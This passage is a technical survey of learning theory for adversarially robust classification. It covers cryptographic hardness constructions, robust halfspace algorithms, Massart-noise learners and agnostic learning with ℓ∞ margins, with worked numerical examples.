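One construction uses an error-correcting code to encode the pair (z, g(z)) for points of class 0 and (z, 1 − g(z)) for points of class 1, where z is a random bit string and g is a function that outputs one bit. The class label is then added in front as an extra bit. An ordinary classifier can read off this label, but an adversary can overwrite it, so a robust classifier has to decode the rest and compare the last bit of the message with g(z). Without the code, no robust classifier would exist, because the adversary could also flip the last bit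 of the message and so turn a point of one class into a point of the other.

If g is so complicated that no fast algorithm can compute it better than guessing, no efficient robust classifier exists, although a slow one does. Almost every function is this complicated, so the result needs no unproved assumption. One drawback is that there may be no fast way to generate the data. Degwekar and colleagues give a version that avoids this drawback but assumes that one-way permutations, a kind of one-way function, exist.

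If g is instead a pseudorandom function, which is fast to compute with a secret key and looks random without it, the key gives an efficient robust classifier. But a learner that sees only examples cannot predict g on a new z, so it cannot find this classifier or any other that beats guessing. This version requires only that one-way functions exist.

Gourdeau and colleagues showed that the same idea works with any class of rules that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense. They repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, so that a majority vote undoes any k flips, and append the label as a last bit. Outputting the last bit solves the ordinary task, but a robust learner cannot rely on it. Anyone with a fast robust learner could therefore learn the original class by encoding the training examples this way, running the learner on them, and classifying each new input by encoding it with a random last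 bit. The proof covers both the robust loss and the exact-in-the-ball error, which compares the classifier with the true rule at the perturbed point. The 2021 journal version makes clear that the original class must be hard to learn on average, not only in the worst case.

The original class can be ordinary. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) concerns juntas, functions that depend on only a few input bits, and decision trees. It assumes that Learning With Errors, a lattice-based cryptographic problem, resists subexponential attacks.

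### Tasks in which the perturbation creates the difficulty

In all the tasks so far, the part that remains after the label is erased would be hard to learn even without an adversary. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge this for their pseudorandom-function task and construct another task that avoids it.

Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, which are the bit strings that satisfy a set of parity conditions. Class 1 contains the same codewords with every bit flipped. Neither class includes a label bit. Given clean examples, a learner can use Gaussian elimination to recover the code quickly, separate the classes, and generate new examples of each.

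The adversary only has to flip some bits at random. Telling the classes apart then means solving learning parity with noise, for which the fastest known algorithms still take almost exponential time. How much noise the adversary may add determines what kind of obstacle the learner faces:

- At about √d flips, whoever generates the code can plant a trapdoor in it that allows fast robust classification. A learner cannot find the trapdoor from examples.
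- At a constant fraction of the bits, such as a tenth, Degwekar and colleagues conjecture that no trapdoor helps, however long someone spends preparing it. Robust classifiers then exist but are all slow.

Even the efficient classifier is therefore far from the best possible robustness.

### Do these tasks carry over to ℓ∞?

Degwekar and colleagues base one version of this task on Learning With Errors and state it directly in the ℓ∞ norm. Every coordinate is a whole number modulo q, and distances wrap around, so q − 1 is next to 0. Class 0 contains the whole-number combinations, modulo q, of some fixed random vectors, and class 1 contains the same points with q/2 added to every coordinate.

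The trapdoor is a matrix T of zeros and ones that sends every unperturbed point of class 0 to zero. If the adversary moves each of the d coordinates of such a point by at most q/(4d), every entry of its product with T stays between −q/4 and q/4. For a point of class 1, each column of T with an odd number of ones adds q/2 to its entry, which takes that entry out of this range. With 1,000 random vectors, the paper's parameters give a modulus q of a billion and about 32,000 coordinates. The classifier then tolerates changes of about 7,800 per coordinate, less than a hundred-thousandth of q.

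Bubeck and colleagues convert the hidden-directions task to the ℓ∞ norm by multiplying each point by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are ±1 and whose rows are perpendicular. This stretches all Euclidean distances by a factor of √d. Since the largest coordinate of a vector is at least its Euclidean length divided by √d, points that were a distance r apart are now at least r apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The label coordinate contributes 0 or ±ρ to every new coordinate, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ρ can still cancel it. The radii stay the same, but the coordinates grow to about √(d log d).

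For bit strings, the conversion to ℓ∞ makes the task simpler. If the bits are written as ±1, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding restores every bit and no error-correcting code is needed. Storing the label as ±ρ instead of ±1 is enough to let a weak adversary erase it. The classifier that rounds the other coordinates and then uses the secret key is efficient and robust. The conversion also removes the objection to the Blum–Blum–Shub task, because there are no flipped bits to repair. Bubeck and colleagues remark without proof that their results hold for ℓ∞, and this argument confirms it.

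With all coordinates scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the tasks tolerate very different ℓ∞ radii:

| Task | Original norm | ℓ∞ radius that an efficient robust classifier tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | Euclidean | order 1/√(d log d) |
| Learning With Errors | ℓ∞ modulo q | 1/(2d) |
| Pseudorandom generator or function | Euclidean or flipped bits | any radius below 1 |

If one-way functions exist, learning on clean data can be easy while robust learning is intractable at an arbitrarily small ℓ∞ radius, even though an efficient classifier exists that withstands nearly the largest radius possible. In the tasks with a label coordinate, the fragile classifier is a halfspace but the robust one is a much more complicated rule, so this does not show that robust halfspaces are hard to learn.

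### Conjunctions and the threshold at log d flips

Gourdeau and colleagues also studied a much simpler class, monotone conjunctions, which output 1 when all the bits in some fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. The points are uniformly random strings of d bits, and the adversary may flip a limited number of bits in each. They measure the exact-in-the-ball error and prove that polynomially many examples are enough if the number of flips is at most of order log d, but not if it grows faster.

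Long conjunctions are hard to identify from random strings. Suppose d = 10,000 and the true rule is one of two 40-bit conjunctions with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each with probability 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. In a sample of a million strings, every label is almost certainly 0, so the learner cannot tell which conjunction is the true rule.

An adversary who can flip 20 bits can exploit this. At least half of all strings have no more than 20 zeros among the 40 bits of the second conjunction. The adversary can change those zeros to ones, which satisfies the second conjunction and leaves the first unsatisfied. The two rules then disagree on the altered string, so any classifier is wrong under at least one of them. Its error is at least about 1/4 when averaged over the two possible rules.

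The standard algorithm succeeds against an adversary limited to about log d flips, which is 13 here. It starts with the conjunction of all the bits and drops each bit that is 0 in some positive example. If the true conjunction has 10 bits, about one string in 1,000 is positive, and each positive example eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant bits. Roughly 20,000 examples include about 20 positive ones, which is usually enough to recover the rule exactly. If the true conjunction has 60 bits, the sample contains no positive examples, and the algorithm effectively always predicts 0. This prediction is nearly always right, because the adversary can satisfy such a conjunction with 13 flips on only about six strings in a million.

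The positive result also holds for distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The journal version of Gourdeau and colleagues' paper extends the result to decision lists that test one bit at a time, and to some that test several bits at a time.

Unlike the cryptographic tasks, this one is hard because the sample contains too little information, so extra computing time would not help. A learner that can ask for the label of any string can recover the conjunction with d questions, each setting a different bit of the all-ones string to 0. The difficulty also depends on the definition of error. Under the robust loss, which uses the original label, always predicting 0 has an error of only 2^(−40) in the example above. The threshold also does not carry over to ℓ∞, where an adversary can flip either no bits or all of them.

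### The dispute over artificial tasks

These tasks use secret primes or appended answer keys, which no one expects to find in photographs. Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question for their thesis was whether a similar result holds for natural distributions. They added that the question is hard even to state, because there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) describes the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues as "cryptography-inspired" and instead gives a complexity bound for robust training of general ReLU networks. Awasthi and colleagues proved NP-hardness for another ordinary class, the signs of degree-2 polynomials.

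*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) cites the artificial tasks as evidence that no general method turns every fast ordinary learner into a fast robust one. The remaining problem is to find out which perturbation sets and kinds of noise allow fast robust learning.

Degwekar and colleagues also argued that natural tasks are unlikely to have this kind of hardness. They proved a converse, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no fast learner can find, then one-way functions exist. The proof applies the adversary to random points of each class, which gives two distributions of perturbed points. No fast algorithm can distinguish the two distributions, because one that did would classify perturbed points better than chance. Yet they overlap very little, because the robust classifier separates them. A known theorem shows how to build a one-way function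 from any two distributions with these properties, provided a fast algorithm can sample from both.

Some tasks even yield a weak form of public-key encryption. The sender encodes a bit by generating a point of the corresponding class and perturbing it, and only the holder of the robust classifier can recover the bit. Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either we can learn robust classifiers quickly or we obtain new cryptography. They would be very surprised if photographs gave rise to public-key encryption, and they conclude that the right algorithm for natural tasks has probably not been found yet.

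That conclusion goes beyond the theorem. The converse applies only if a single fast adversary reduces every efficient learner to guessing. Attacks on neural networks usually adapt to the particular network, and Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against adaptive adversaries implies any cryptography. The theorem also does not rule out natural tasks that are hard in a milder way, for example if fast learners reached 70% robust accuracy where 99% is possible.

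Later results support the optimistic view more directly, though only for particular models of data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies a two-layer network on image-like data made of patches that contain both robust and fragile features. Standard training produces a non-robust network, while adversarial training provably produces a robust one. In this model, the vulnerability comes from the training method rather than from a computational barrier.

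*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an agnostic learner that outputs a classifier robust to Euclidean perturbations, for a family of bell-shaped distributions that includes the Gaussian. In November 2026, Lange and colleagues extended the approach on Gaussian data to all classes of rules with small boundary volume. For small perturbation radii, their running time nearly matches the statistical query lower bound for ordinary agnostic learning, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time.

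These results are compatible with the hidden-directions task. The task's data match many moments of a Gaussian but are not Gaussian, because the secret components cluster around the points of A and B. A guarantee for Gaussian data therefore need not hold for these data.

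## Robust halfspaces from clean or randomly mislabelled data, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, Awasthi and colleagues proved that if some halfspace classifies clean data robustly under ℓ∞ perturbation, a polynomial-time learner can find one that is robust at the same radius. The hardness of the cryptographic tasks therefore does not extend to halfspaces on clean data.

### A linear program for the ℓ∞ margin

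The learner needs weights that satisfy y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ γ‖w‖₁ for every example in the sample. The left side is linear in w, but the right side contains absolute values. Splitting these into cases would give 2^d inequalities per example, one for each pattern of signs. It is cheaper to add a variable aᵢ for each coordinate, as an upper bound on |wᵢ|, and to look for w and a with

- −aᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every coordinate i,
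- a₁ + … + a_d ≤ 1,
- y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example.

The first two conditions ensure ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, so the third implies the margin condition. Conversely, any halfspace with zero robust loss on the sample satisfies all three once we scale it to ‖w‖₁ = 1 and set aᵢ = |wᵢ|. This is a linear program with 2d variables and n + 2d + 1 inequalities, compared with d variables and n inequalities for ordinary learning on clean data. If we replace γ by a variable and maximize it, the program finds the largest radius at which some halfspace has zero robust loss on the sample.

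In a small example, the points (0.8, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) have label +1, and (0, −0.6) has label −1. The weights (0.9, 0.1) classify all three correctly, with scores of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.06, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.1 can flip the third. The program returns (0.5, 0.5), with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. No halfspace through the origin tolerates a larger radius, because at radius 0.3 the adversary can move the first point to (0.5, −0.5) and the third to (0.3, −0.3). These lie in the same direction from the origin, so every such halfspace gives them the same label, although their true labels differ.

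About d/ε examples are enough, up to a factor of log(1/ε), because robust halfspaces have the same VC dimension as ordinary ones and the usual argument for clean data applies. Under Euclidean perturbation, the first two conditions become ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, which is still a convex constraint, so the problem stays easy.

### Degree-2 polynomials are hard even on clean data

The same approach fails for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, a slightly richer class. Each function labels x by the sign of a polynomial such as x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + x₂ − 1. Ordinary learning of this class on clean data is again a linear program, because the polynomial's value at a given point is linear in its coefficients. With 100 coordinates, the polynomial has 5,151 coefficients.

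For robust learning, the polynomial must also keep the same sign throughout the cube around each example, and even checking this is NP-hard. But the difficulty of checking doesn't by itself make learning hard. If all the data are at a single point, for example, a constant classifier is robust and no check is needed. Awasthi and colleagues therefore build a sample that only one degree-2 classifier can fit robustly.

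The reduction starts from a quadratic q(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over pairs i < j, and the hard problem of deciding whether its maximum over vectors of ±1 entries is below s or above Ks. It adds a coordinate v, and the target classifier is the sign of q(x) − v. About d² labelled points force every degree-2 classifier that makes no mistakes to have nearly these coefficients, up to scaling. The key labelled point has x = 0, v = 2/s and label −1.

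Let the radius be 1/s. The adversary can lower v to 1/s and can raise q(x) from 0 to 1/s² times the maximum of q. If that maximum is below s, then q(x) stays below 1/s and the label does not change. If the maximum is above Ks, an adversary with a much smaller radius, of order 1/√K times the original, can flip the label, because the largest value of q it can reach grows with the square of the radius.

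A proper learner that gave up less than a factor of order √K in the radius would therefore solve the original problem. Earlier work had shown that this problem is hard for K = (log d)^c, for some constant c > 0, unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms. At the full radius, Awasthi and colleagues assume only that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithms. Under that assumption, for any constant ε < 1/4, no efficient proper learner can guarantee a robust error below ε, even when some degree-2 classifier has robust error zero. The theorem does not cover improper learners.

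Their positive result loses a factor of order √(log d) in the radius. To search the cube |tᵢ| ≤ γ for a bad shift t of an example, they replace each number tᵢ by a vector of length at most γ and each product tᵢtⱼ by an inner product. The search becomes a semidefinite program, solvable in polynomial time. Ordinary numbers are a special case of vectors, so the relaxed maximum is at least the true one. If the relaxed maximum leaves the label unchanged, the example is therefore safe. Otherwise, the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers with a random Gaussian projection. With constant probability, the resulting shift is at least as damaging as the worst shift in the cube. But the largest of d Gaussian numbers is about √(log d) times their typical size, so the shift may lie outside the cube by a factor of this order.

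If some degree-2 classifier has zero robust error at radius γ, the learner finds one with robust error at most ε at a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log d). For d = 10,000 coordinates, that factor is about 3, ignoring constants. Reducing the factor to a smaller power of log d would also improve on the best known approximation algorithm for maximizing q, so a quick improvement is unlikely.

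Awasthi and colleagues also tried a version of the relaxation on a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits to resist perturbations of radius 0.3. They took 800 random digits on which a standard gradient search had found no bad perturbation, and found one for 244 of them. Evidently, gradient search alone can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds.

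### Which perturbation sets allow efficient learning

The linear program relies on a formula for the worst ℓ∞ shift. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) asked what a learner needs to handle other perturbation sets U(x), such as all small rotations of an image.

They first note that it is enough to consider convex perturbation sets U(x). If a halfspace gives two points the label y, it also gives y to every point on the segment between them, so a halfspace that labels all of U(x) correctly also labels its convex hull correctly.

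The requirement they arrive at is a separation oracle. This is a procedure that takes x and a point z and either confirms that z lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and U(x) on the other. For an ℓ∞ cube it only has to find a coordinate in which z and x differ by more than γ. Given a fast oracle, the ellipsoid method finds a robust halfspace on clean data:

1. Keep an ellipsoid in the space of weights that contains suitable solutions, and take its centre w as the candidate.
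2. For each example, search U(x) for a point z that w mislabels. If there is none for any example, output w.
3. Otherwise, every robust halfspace w′ satisfies y⟨w′, z⟩ > 0, while w does not. Cut away the half of the ellipsoid that violates this inequality, enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and return to step 1.

Suppose the candidate in the three-example problem is (0.9, 0.1) and the radius is 0.25. The adversary can move the negative example to (0.25, −0.35), where the weighted sum is +0.19. Every robust halfspace must therefore satisfy 0.35w₂ > 0.25w₁, which rules out the candidate and many others. The method needs on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits in the solutions and the data.

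Step 2 searches for a point in U(x) that w mislabels. The set U(x) and the set of points that w mislabels are both convex, so a second run of the ellipsoid method can do the search using the separation oracle. Awasthi and colleagues had used the same outer loop with their semidefinite relaxation in step 2, and that relaxation causes the degree-2 learner's loss of a √(log d) factor.

Montasser and colleagues also prove a partial converse. A fast procedure that computes the robust loss of any halfspace, with an offset allowed, on any example can be used to build an approximate separation oracle for U(x), which may err by a small distance near the surface of U(x). To test whether z belongs to U(x), the oracle searches for a halfspace that labels all of U(x) positive and z negative. The loss procedure can check whether a given halfspace labels all of U(x) positive, and known methods turn this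 check into a search.

This shows what is needed to compute the robust loss. Learning might need less, since a learner might conceivably find a robust halfspace without being able to compute its loss. Still, the two papers' results are consistent. A degree-2 classifier becomes a halfspace under the map that makes every product xᵢxⱼ a coordinate, and the perturbation set becomes the image of a cube under that map. An efficient separation oracle for the convex hull of that image would make the NP-hard check easy.

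### Labels flipped at random

A single wrong label can leave the linear program without a solution. Montasser and colleagues handle the mildest kind of noise, random classification noise. In this model, some halfspace w* classifies every point correctly with margin above γ, and each label is then flipped independently with the same probability η < 1/2. No classifier can predict the flips, so the best possible robust error is η, and the learner aims for η + ε.

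They minimize a convex loss of the score s = y⟨w, x⟩ over weights with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1:

- (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ,
- λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ.

When λ = 0, this is the hinge loss used in support vector machines, which stops falling once the score reaches γ. When λ > 0, the loss keeps falling beyond γ, but less steeply. Montasser and colleagues set λ slightly above η, but the calculation is simplest when λ = η.

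Let m be the score that a point would have under its unflipped label. The actual score is m with probability 1 − η and −m with probability η. For η = 0.1, the expected loss of a point is:

| Score under the unflipped label | −γ | 0 | γ/2 | γ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The expected loss is constant once m exceeds γ. A flipped label adds more loss as m grows, but the unflipped labels at the same point offset the increase exactly. The halfspace w* therefore attains the minimum of 0.18 at every point, and any point with m ≤ γ/2 has an expected loss at least 0.36 higher. If the learner's average loss is within 0.0036 of the minimum, at most 1% of points can have m ≤ γ/2, so its robust error at radius γ/2 is at most η plus 0.9%.

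The same calculation works at radius (1 − ν)γ for any ν > 0, but the penalty shrinks in proportion to ν. It vanishes at the full radius γ, because a point just short of γ incurs almost no penalty.

To minimize the loss, Montasser and colleagues use stochastic mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent. Under the ℓ1 constraint it multiplies the weights by small correction factors instead of adding to them, and each step uses one new example and takes time proportional to d. With λ = η, the number of examples is of order

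log d / (ε²ν²γ²(1 − 2η)²).

For constant η, this matches the sample size that suffices for competing with OPT_γ when computing time is unlimited. For constant ν, the running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/γ and 1/(1 − 2η). Montasser and colleagues state the same dependence on ε, γ and η for ν = 1/2, but with their choice of λ the proof needs an accuracy of order εγ in the average loss, which would raise 1/γ² to 1/γ⁴. Setting λ = η removes the extra factor. A learner that doesn't know η can try a fine grid of values and keep the output that performs best in testing.

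The method covers every ℓp perturbation, and the log d disappears for Euclidean perturbation. Under random label noise, ℓ∞ and Euclidean robustness are therefore almost equally easy to learn at the same margin.

### Massart noise

Real labelling errors are rarely uniform, since annotators make more mistakes on blurred images than on sharp ones. Under Massart noise, each point x has its label flipped with its own probability η(x), which is unknown to the learner and at most η < 1/2. Algorithms for random noise at rate η fail in this setting, even though fewer labels are wrong.

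This is because a minimizer of the loss above may misclassify noisy points to push clean ones further from the boundary. For example, let γ = 0.1 and λ = η = 0.4. For a point whose label is never flipped, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 1.6. For a point whose label is flipped with probability 0.4, lowering m from γ to −γ misclassifies the point but raises the expected loss by only 0.24.

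For decades nobody had an efficient method. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), researchers did not know until recently whether an efficient algorithm could reach even 49% error when η was 1%. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos reached an error of η + ε in polynomial time.

Two later papers brought the sample size for learning margin halfspaces close to what efficient algorithms seem to need. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, and Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, independently gave proper learners that use about 1/(γ²ε²) examples. Earlier efficient methods used 1/(γ⁴ε³). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sample size falls from ten billion to a million, ignoring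 constants and logarithms.

Both divide each example's contribution to the loss by roughly |⟨w, x⟩|, where w is the current weight vector, so that points far from the boundary don't dominate. They cap the factor 1/|⟨w, x⟩| at about 1/γ so that points very near the boundary don't dominate either. The update of Chandrasekaran and colleagues is hardly longer than the Perceptron's.

The guaranteed error of η + ε can be far above the best achievable error. If 1% of points are mislabelled with probability 40% and the rest are never mislabelled, the best halfspace has error 0.4%, but the guarantee is only 40% + ε. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general, and *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) bases such evidence on cryptographic assumptions.

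Both guarantees also cover only the 0-1 loss. The true halfspace has a Euclidean margin, but the learned classifier's boundary may pass very close to most of the data. Montasser and colleagues had left robust learning under Massart noise open, and neither paper settles it. For the 0-1 loss, an ℓ∞ margin of γ is enough, because it converts into a Euclidean margin of at least γ/√d, which gives a sample size of about d/(γ²ε²).

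Work from 2026 also uses only the 0-1 loss. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies targets that change slowly over time. It proves that, with unlimited computation, the excess error can be smaller under Massart noise than under agnostic noise, of order √(dΔ) instead of (dΔ)^(1/3), where Δ is the rate of drift. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey chapter from November, finds that empirical risk minimization needs no more data under malicious label noise than under random noise.

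### When the errors can fall anywhere

Random flips are harmless on average because each location also produces correctly labelled examples, but arbitrary errors can all fall in one place. Suppose γ = 0.01 and w* classifies 99% of examples correctly with margin γ, while the remaining 1% are far from the boundary with the wrong label and a score of −1. The hinge loss of each mislabelled example is 101, so w* has an average loss of 1.01. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of 1 on every example, so a useless classifier has a lower average loss than one that is 99% accurate.

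Assumptions about the data help to some extent. In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) analysed adversarial training of halfspaces with arbitrary label errors, on distributions that don't concentrate too much in any thin strip. With a suitable non-convex loss, the robust error is of order OPT_γ under Euclidean perturbation and d^(1/4)·OPT_γ under ℓ∞. With d = 10,000 coordinates the extra factor is 10, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is of little use once OPT_γ exceeds about 5%. The standard convex loss gives weaker bounds in both norms.

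Without such assumptions, Daniely's theorem rules out a constant-factor guarantee in time polynomial in all the parameters, even for the 0-1 loss, if the parity assumption holds. The computational difficulty for halfspaces therefore comes from arbitrary label errors, not from the margin requirement, which alone adds only a few variables to a linear program.

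## Algorithms for agnostic learning with an ℓ∞ margin, 2020

Even when label errors can fall anywhere, a proper learner can find robust halfspaces under ℓ∞ perturbation in polynomial time for any fixed radius γ, although the degree of the polynomial grows quickly as γ shrinks. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this in 2020. The output of their learner has (1−ν)γ-margin error at most

(1 + δ)·OPT_γ + ε.

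This guarantee relaxes exact agnostic learning in two ways. The benchmark OPT_γ uses the full radius γ, but the learner's halfspace only has to withstand perturbations of radius (1−ν)γ. The learner's halfspace may also make up to 1 + δ times as many errors as the best halfspace. For example, if γ, ν and δ are all 0.1 and the best halfspace has robust error 5% at radius 0.1, the learner's halfspace has robust error at most 5.5% + ε at radius 0.09.

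### Why the learner needs a smaller radius

In an appendix, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the problem is intractable when ν = 0, meaning that the learner must keep the full radius. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomized algorithms, no proper learner for this case runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, even when γ = 0.5 and the error is allowed to be as large as any constant multiple of OPT_γ.

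The proof starts from a 1997 theorem of Sanjeev Arora, László Babai, Jacques Stern and Z. Sweedyk about ordinary halfspaces, with no margin. For every constant α, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples on which some halfspace with non-negative weights has error at most ε from samples on which every halfspace has error above αε. Two changes turn such a sample into one with a margin of 0.5:

1. Append to each point a new coordinate that equals its label y.
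2. Add many copies of the point (1, …, 1, 0) with label +1, so that they outnumber the original points by a factor of more than α.

The new coordinate reveals the label, and the copies limit how much weight a halfspace can put on it. To classify the copies with margin 0.5, the weights on the original coordinates must add up to at least 0.5. Since ‖w‖₁ = 1, the new coordinate has weight at most 0.5 and adds at most 0.5 to any score. An original point can then reach a score of 0.5 only if its original coordinates contribute zero or more, which means that the original weights classify it correctly, apart from ties. The original weights of a robust halfspace for the new sample therefore define an accurate halfspace for the old one.

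Conversely, an accurate halfspace with non-negative weights becomes a robust one if we halve its weights and put 0.5 on the new coordinate. For example, the weights (0.7, 0.3) become (0.35, 0.15, 0.5). The point (0.5, −0.4) with label +1 had a score of 0.23 and now has 0.115 + 0.5 = 0.615, which is above 0.5. The point (−0.5, 0.4) with label +1 had a score of −0.23 and now has 0.385, so it still counts as an error.

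The construction fails if the radius is even slightly smaller. With ν = 0.1, the learner needs scores of only 0.45. It can put weight 0.55 on the new coordinate and 0.45 on the others, and an original point then counts as correct as long as its original coordinates contribute at least −0.1. This includes points that the original weights narrowly misclassify, and the 1997 theorem does not show that this easier problem is hard.

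Diakonikolas and colleagues add that if ETH holds, the lower bound rises to 2^((d/ε)^c) for some constant c > 0. A bound of this form also follows from the weaker assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT with N variables, even a randomized one, needs time at least 2^(N^b) for some constant b > 0.

The appendix covers only ν = 0, so it does not explain why the learner should also accept an error factor of 1 + δ. A simple search shows the benefit of allowing this factor.

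### Searching over a few coordinates

Under the ℓ1 scaling, a small number of coordinates can approximate any halfspace. Let w* be the halfspace whose γ-margin error is OPT_γ, with ‖w*‖₁ = 1, and let all the data have coordinates between −1 and 1. The values |w*ᵢ| sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. We draw T coordinates independently, choosing i with probability |w*ᵢ|, and give each draw a weight of 1/T with the sign of w*ᵢ. For w* = (0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1), ten draws might pick the first coordinate five times, the second three times and the third twice, giving the weights (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0).

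For any fixed point x, the new score is an average of T independent numbers between −1 and 1, and its expected value is the score under w*. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such an average strays from its mean, the new score falls short of the old one by νγ or more with probability at most

exp(−Tν²γ²/2).

This is at most ε when T is at least 2·ln(1/ε)/(ν²γ²), so each point that w* classifies with margin γ keeps a margin of at least (1−ν)γ with probability at least 1 − ε. The expected (1−ν)γ-margin error of the new halfspace over the random draws is therefore at most OPT_γ + ε, so at least one choice of T coordinates has error no larger than this.

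The learner cannot make these draws because it does not know w*, so it tries every possible outcome instead. Each draw has 2d possibilities, a coordinate and a sign, so there are (2d)^T candidates. The learner computes the (1−ν)γ-margin error of each on the sample and keeps the one with the lowest error. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, used the same kind of sampling to explain why weighted votes of many simple classifiers do well on new data. Here each coordinate corresponds to one of those classifiers.

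The search takes time d^O(log(1/ε)/(ν²γ²)) and achieves α = 1. The number of draws does not depend on d, but it is large, about 590 for γ = 1/4, ν = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. It also depends on ε, and reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the exponent. If the learner accepts an error factor of 1 + δ, it can replace log(1/ε) in the exponent with log(1/δ). The running time is then a fixed polynomial in d and 1/ε for fixed γ, ν and δ.

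### Turning an online learner into an agnostic one

The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues relies on online learning, in which labelled points arrive one at a time. Before each point, the learner chooses a weight vector w. It makes a mistake if w fails to classify the point with margin (1−ν)γ, and it may then change w. A mistake bound M means that the learner makes at most M mistakes on a sequence of any length, provided that some halfspace classifies every point in it with margin γ.

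On clean data, such a learner can simply cycle through the sample until it stops making mistakes. On noisy data the mistake bound no longer applies, because no halfspace fits every point, and a few wrong labels could keep changing w forever. The algorithm therefore shows the online learner only a short list of points, chosen at random from those it gets wrong:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Run the online learner on the list to obtain w.
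3. Collect the sample points that w fails to classify with margin (1−ν)γ. If there are none, output w. Otherwise, toss a fair coin and output w if it lands heads.
4. If it lands tails, pick one of the collected points at random, add it to the list and return to step 2. After M + 1 additions, stop and output the last w.

Call a sample point bad if the best halfspace w* fails to classify it with margin γ. A run goes well if it never adds a bad point to the list and never stops in step 3 with a w whose error exceeds (1 + δ)·OPT_γ. In each round, this has a probability of at least δ/4:

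- If the error of w is above (1 + δ)·OPT_γ, the coin must land tails, which has probability 1/2. The collected points outnumber the bad points by a factor of more than 1 + δ, so at least a share δ/(1 + δ) of them are not bad. This share is at least δ/2, and multiplying it by 1/2 gives δ/4.
- If the error of w is at most (1 + δ)·OPT_γ, the run succeeds when the algorithm outputs w, which has probability at least 1/2.

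For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 sample points are bad and δ = 0.2. If w fails on more than 120 points, at least a sixth of those failures are on points that are not bad.

There are at most M + 1 rounds, so the whole run goes well with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1). Such a run must stop in step 3. Otherwise the list would contain M + 1 points that w* classifies with margin γ, and the online learner would have made a mistake on every one, which contradicts the mistake bound.

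A single run is fast but rarely succeeds. With M = 5, the guaranteed chance of success is one in 4,096 for δ = 1 and about one in four billion for δ = 0.1. The learner therefore repeats the run a small multiple of (4/δ)^(M+1) times and keeps the halfspace with the smallest (1−ν)γ-margin error on the sample. The full algorithm uses half of the slack ν for this search and the other half for the difference between the sample and the distribution. On the order of log d/(ε²ν²γ²) examples are enough to keep that difference within its half.

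The algorithm draws only from the points that w gets wrong, where the chance of drawing a useful point depends only on δ. If it drew from the whole sample, a useful point might turn up only once in 1/ε draws, and M useful draws in a row would take about (1/ε)^M attempts.

OPT_γ is unknown, so the algorithm cannot check when w is good enough and uses a coin instead. A learner that saves every w and compares them all at the end does not need the coin. The chance of a useful draw is then at least 1 − 1/α, where α = 1 + δ, and M useful draws are enough. For large α, the number of runs needed is roughly e^(M/α), so a learner with a weaker error target is much faster. Once α is of order M, a constant number of runs is enough.

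A referee for NeurIPS, where Diakonikolas and colleagues published the result, asked whether the Perceptron could be used directly, since its analysis already shows that a combination of about 1/γ² examples gives a good classifier. It can in the Euclidean case, because a version of the Perceptron that also updates on points with too small a margin has a suitable mistake bound. The reduction works with any online learner, so the difference between norms comes entirely from the mistake bound M.

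### Mistake bounds for Euclidean and ℓ∞ margins

Diakonikolas and colleagues take their online learner from Gentile's *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm* (2001). The learner handles any ℓp norm with p ≥ 2 and makes at most order (p − 1)/(ν²γ²) mistakes. Roughly, it keeps a running total θ of the vectors yx on which it made mistakes, and sets each weight wᵢ in proportion to |θᵢ|^(p−1), with the sign of θᵢ. For p = 2 the weights are proportional to θ itself, as in the Perceptron. A larger p exaggerates the differences between coordinates. With p = 13.8, an entry of θ twice as large as another gets about 7,000 times the weight. In Gentile's experiments on artificial data, a large p worked much better than p = 2 when only a few coordinates were relevant.

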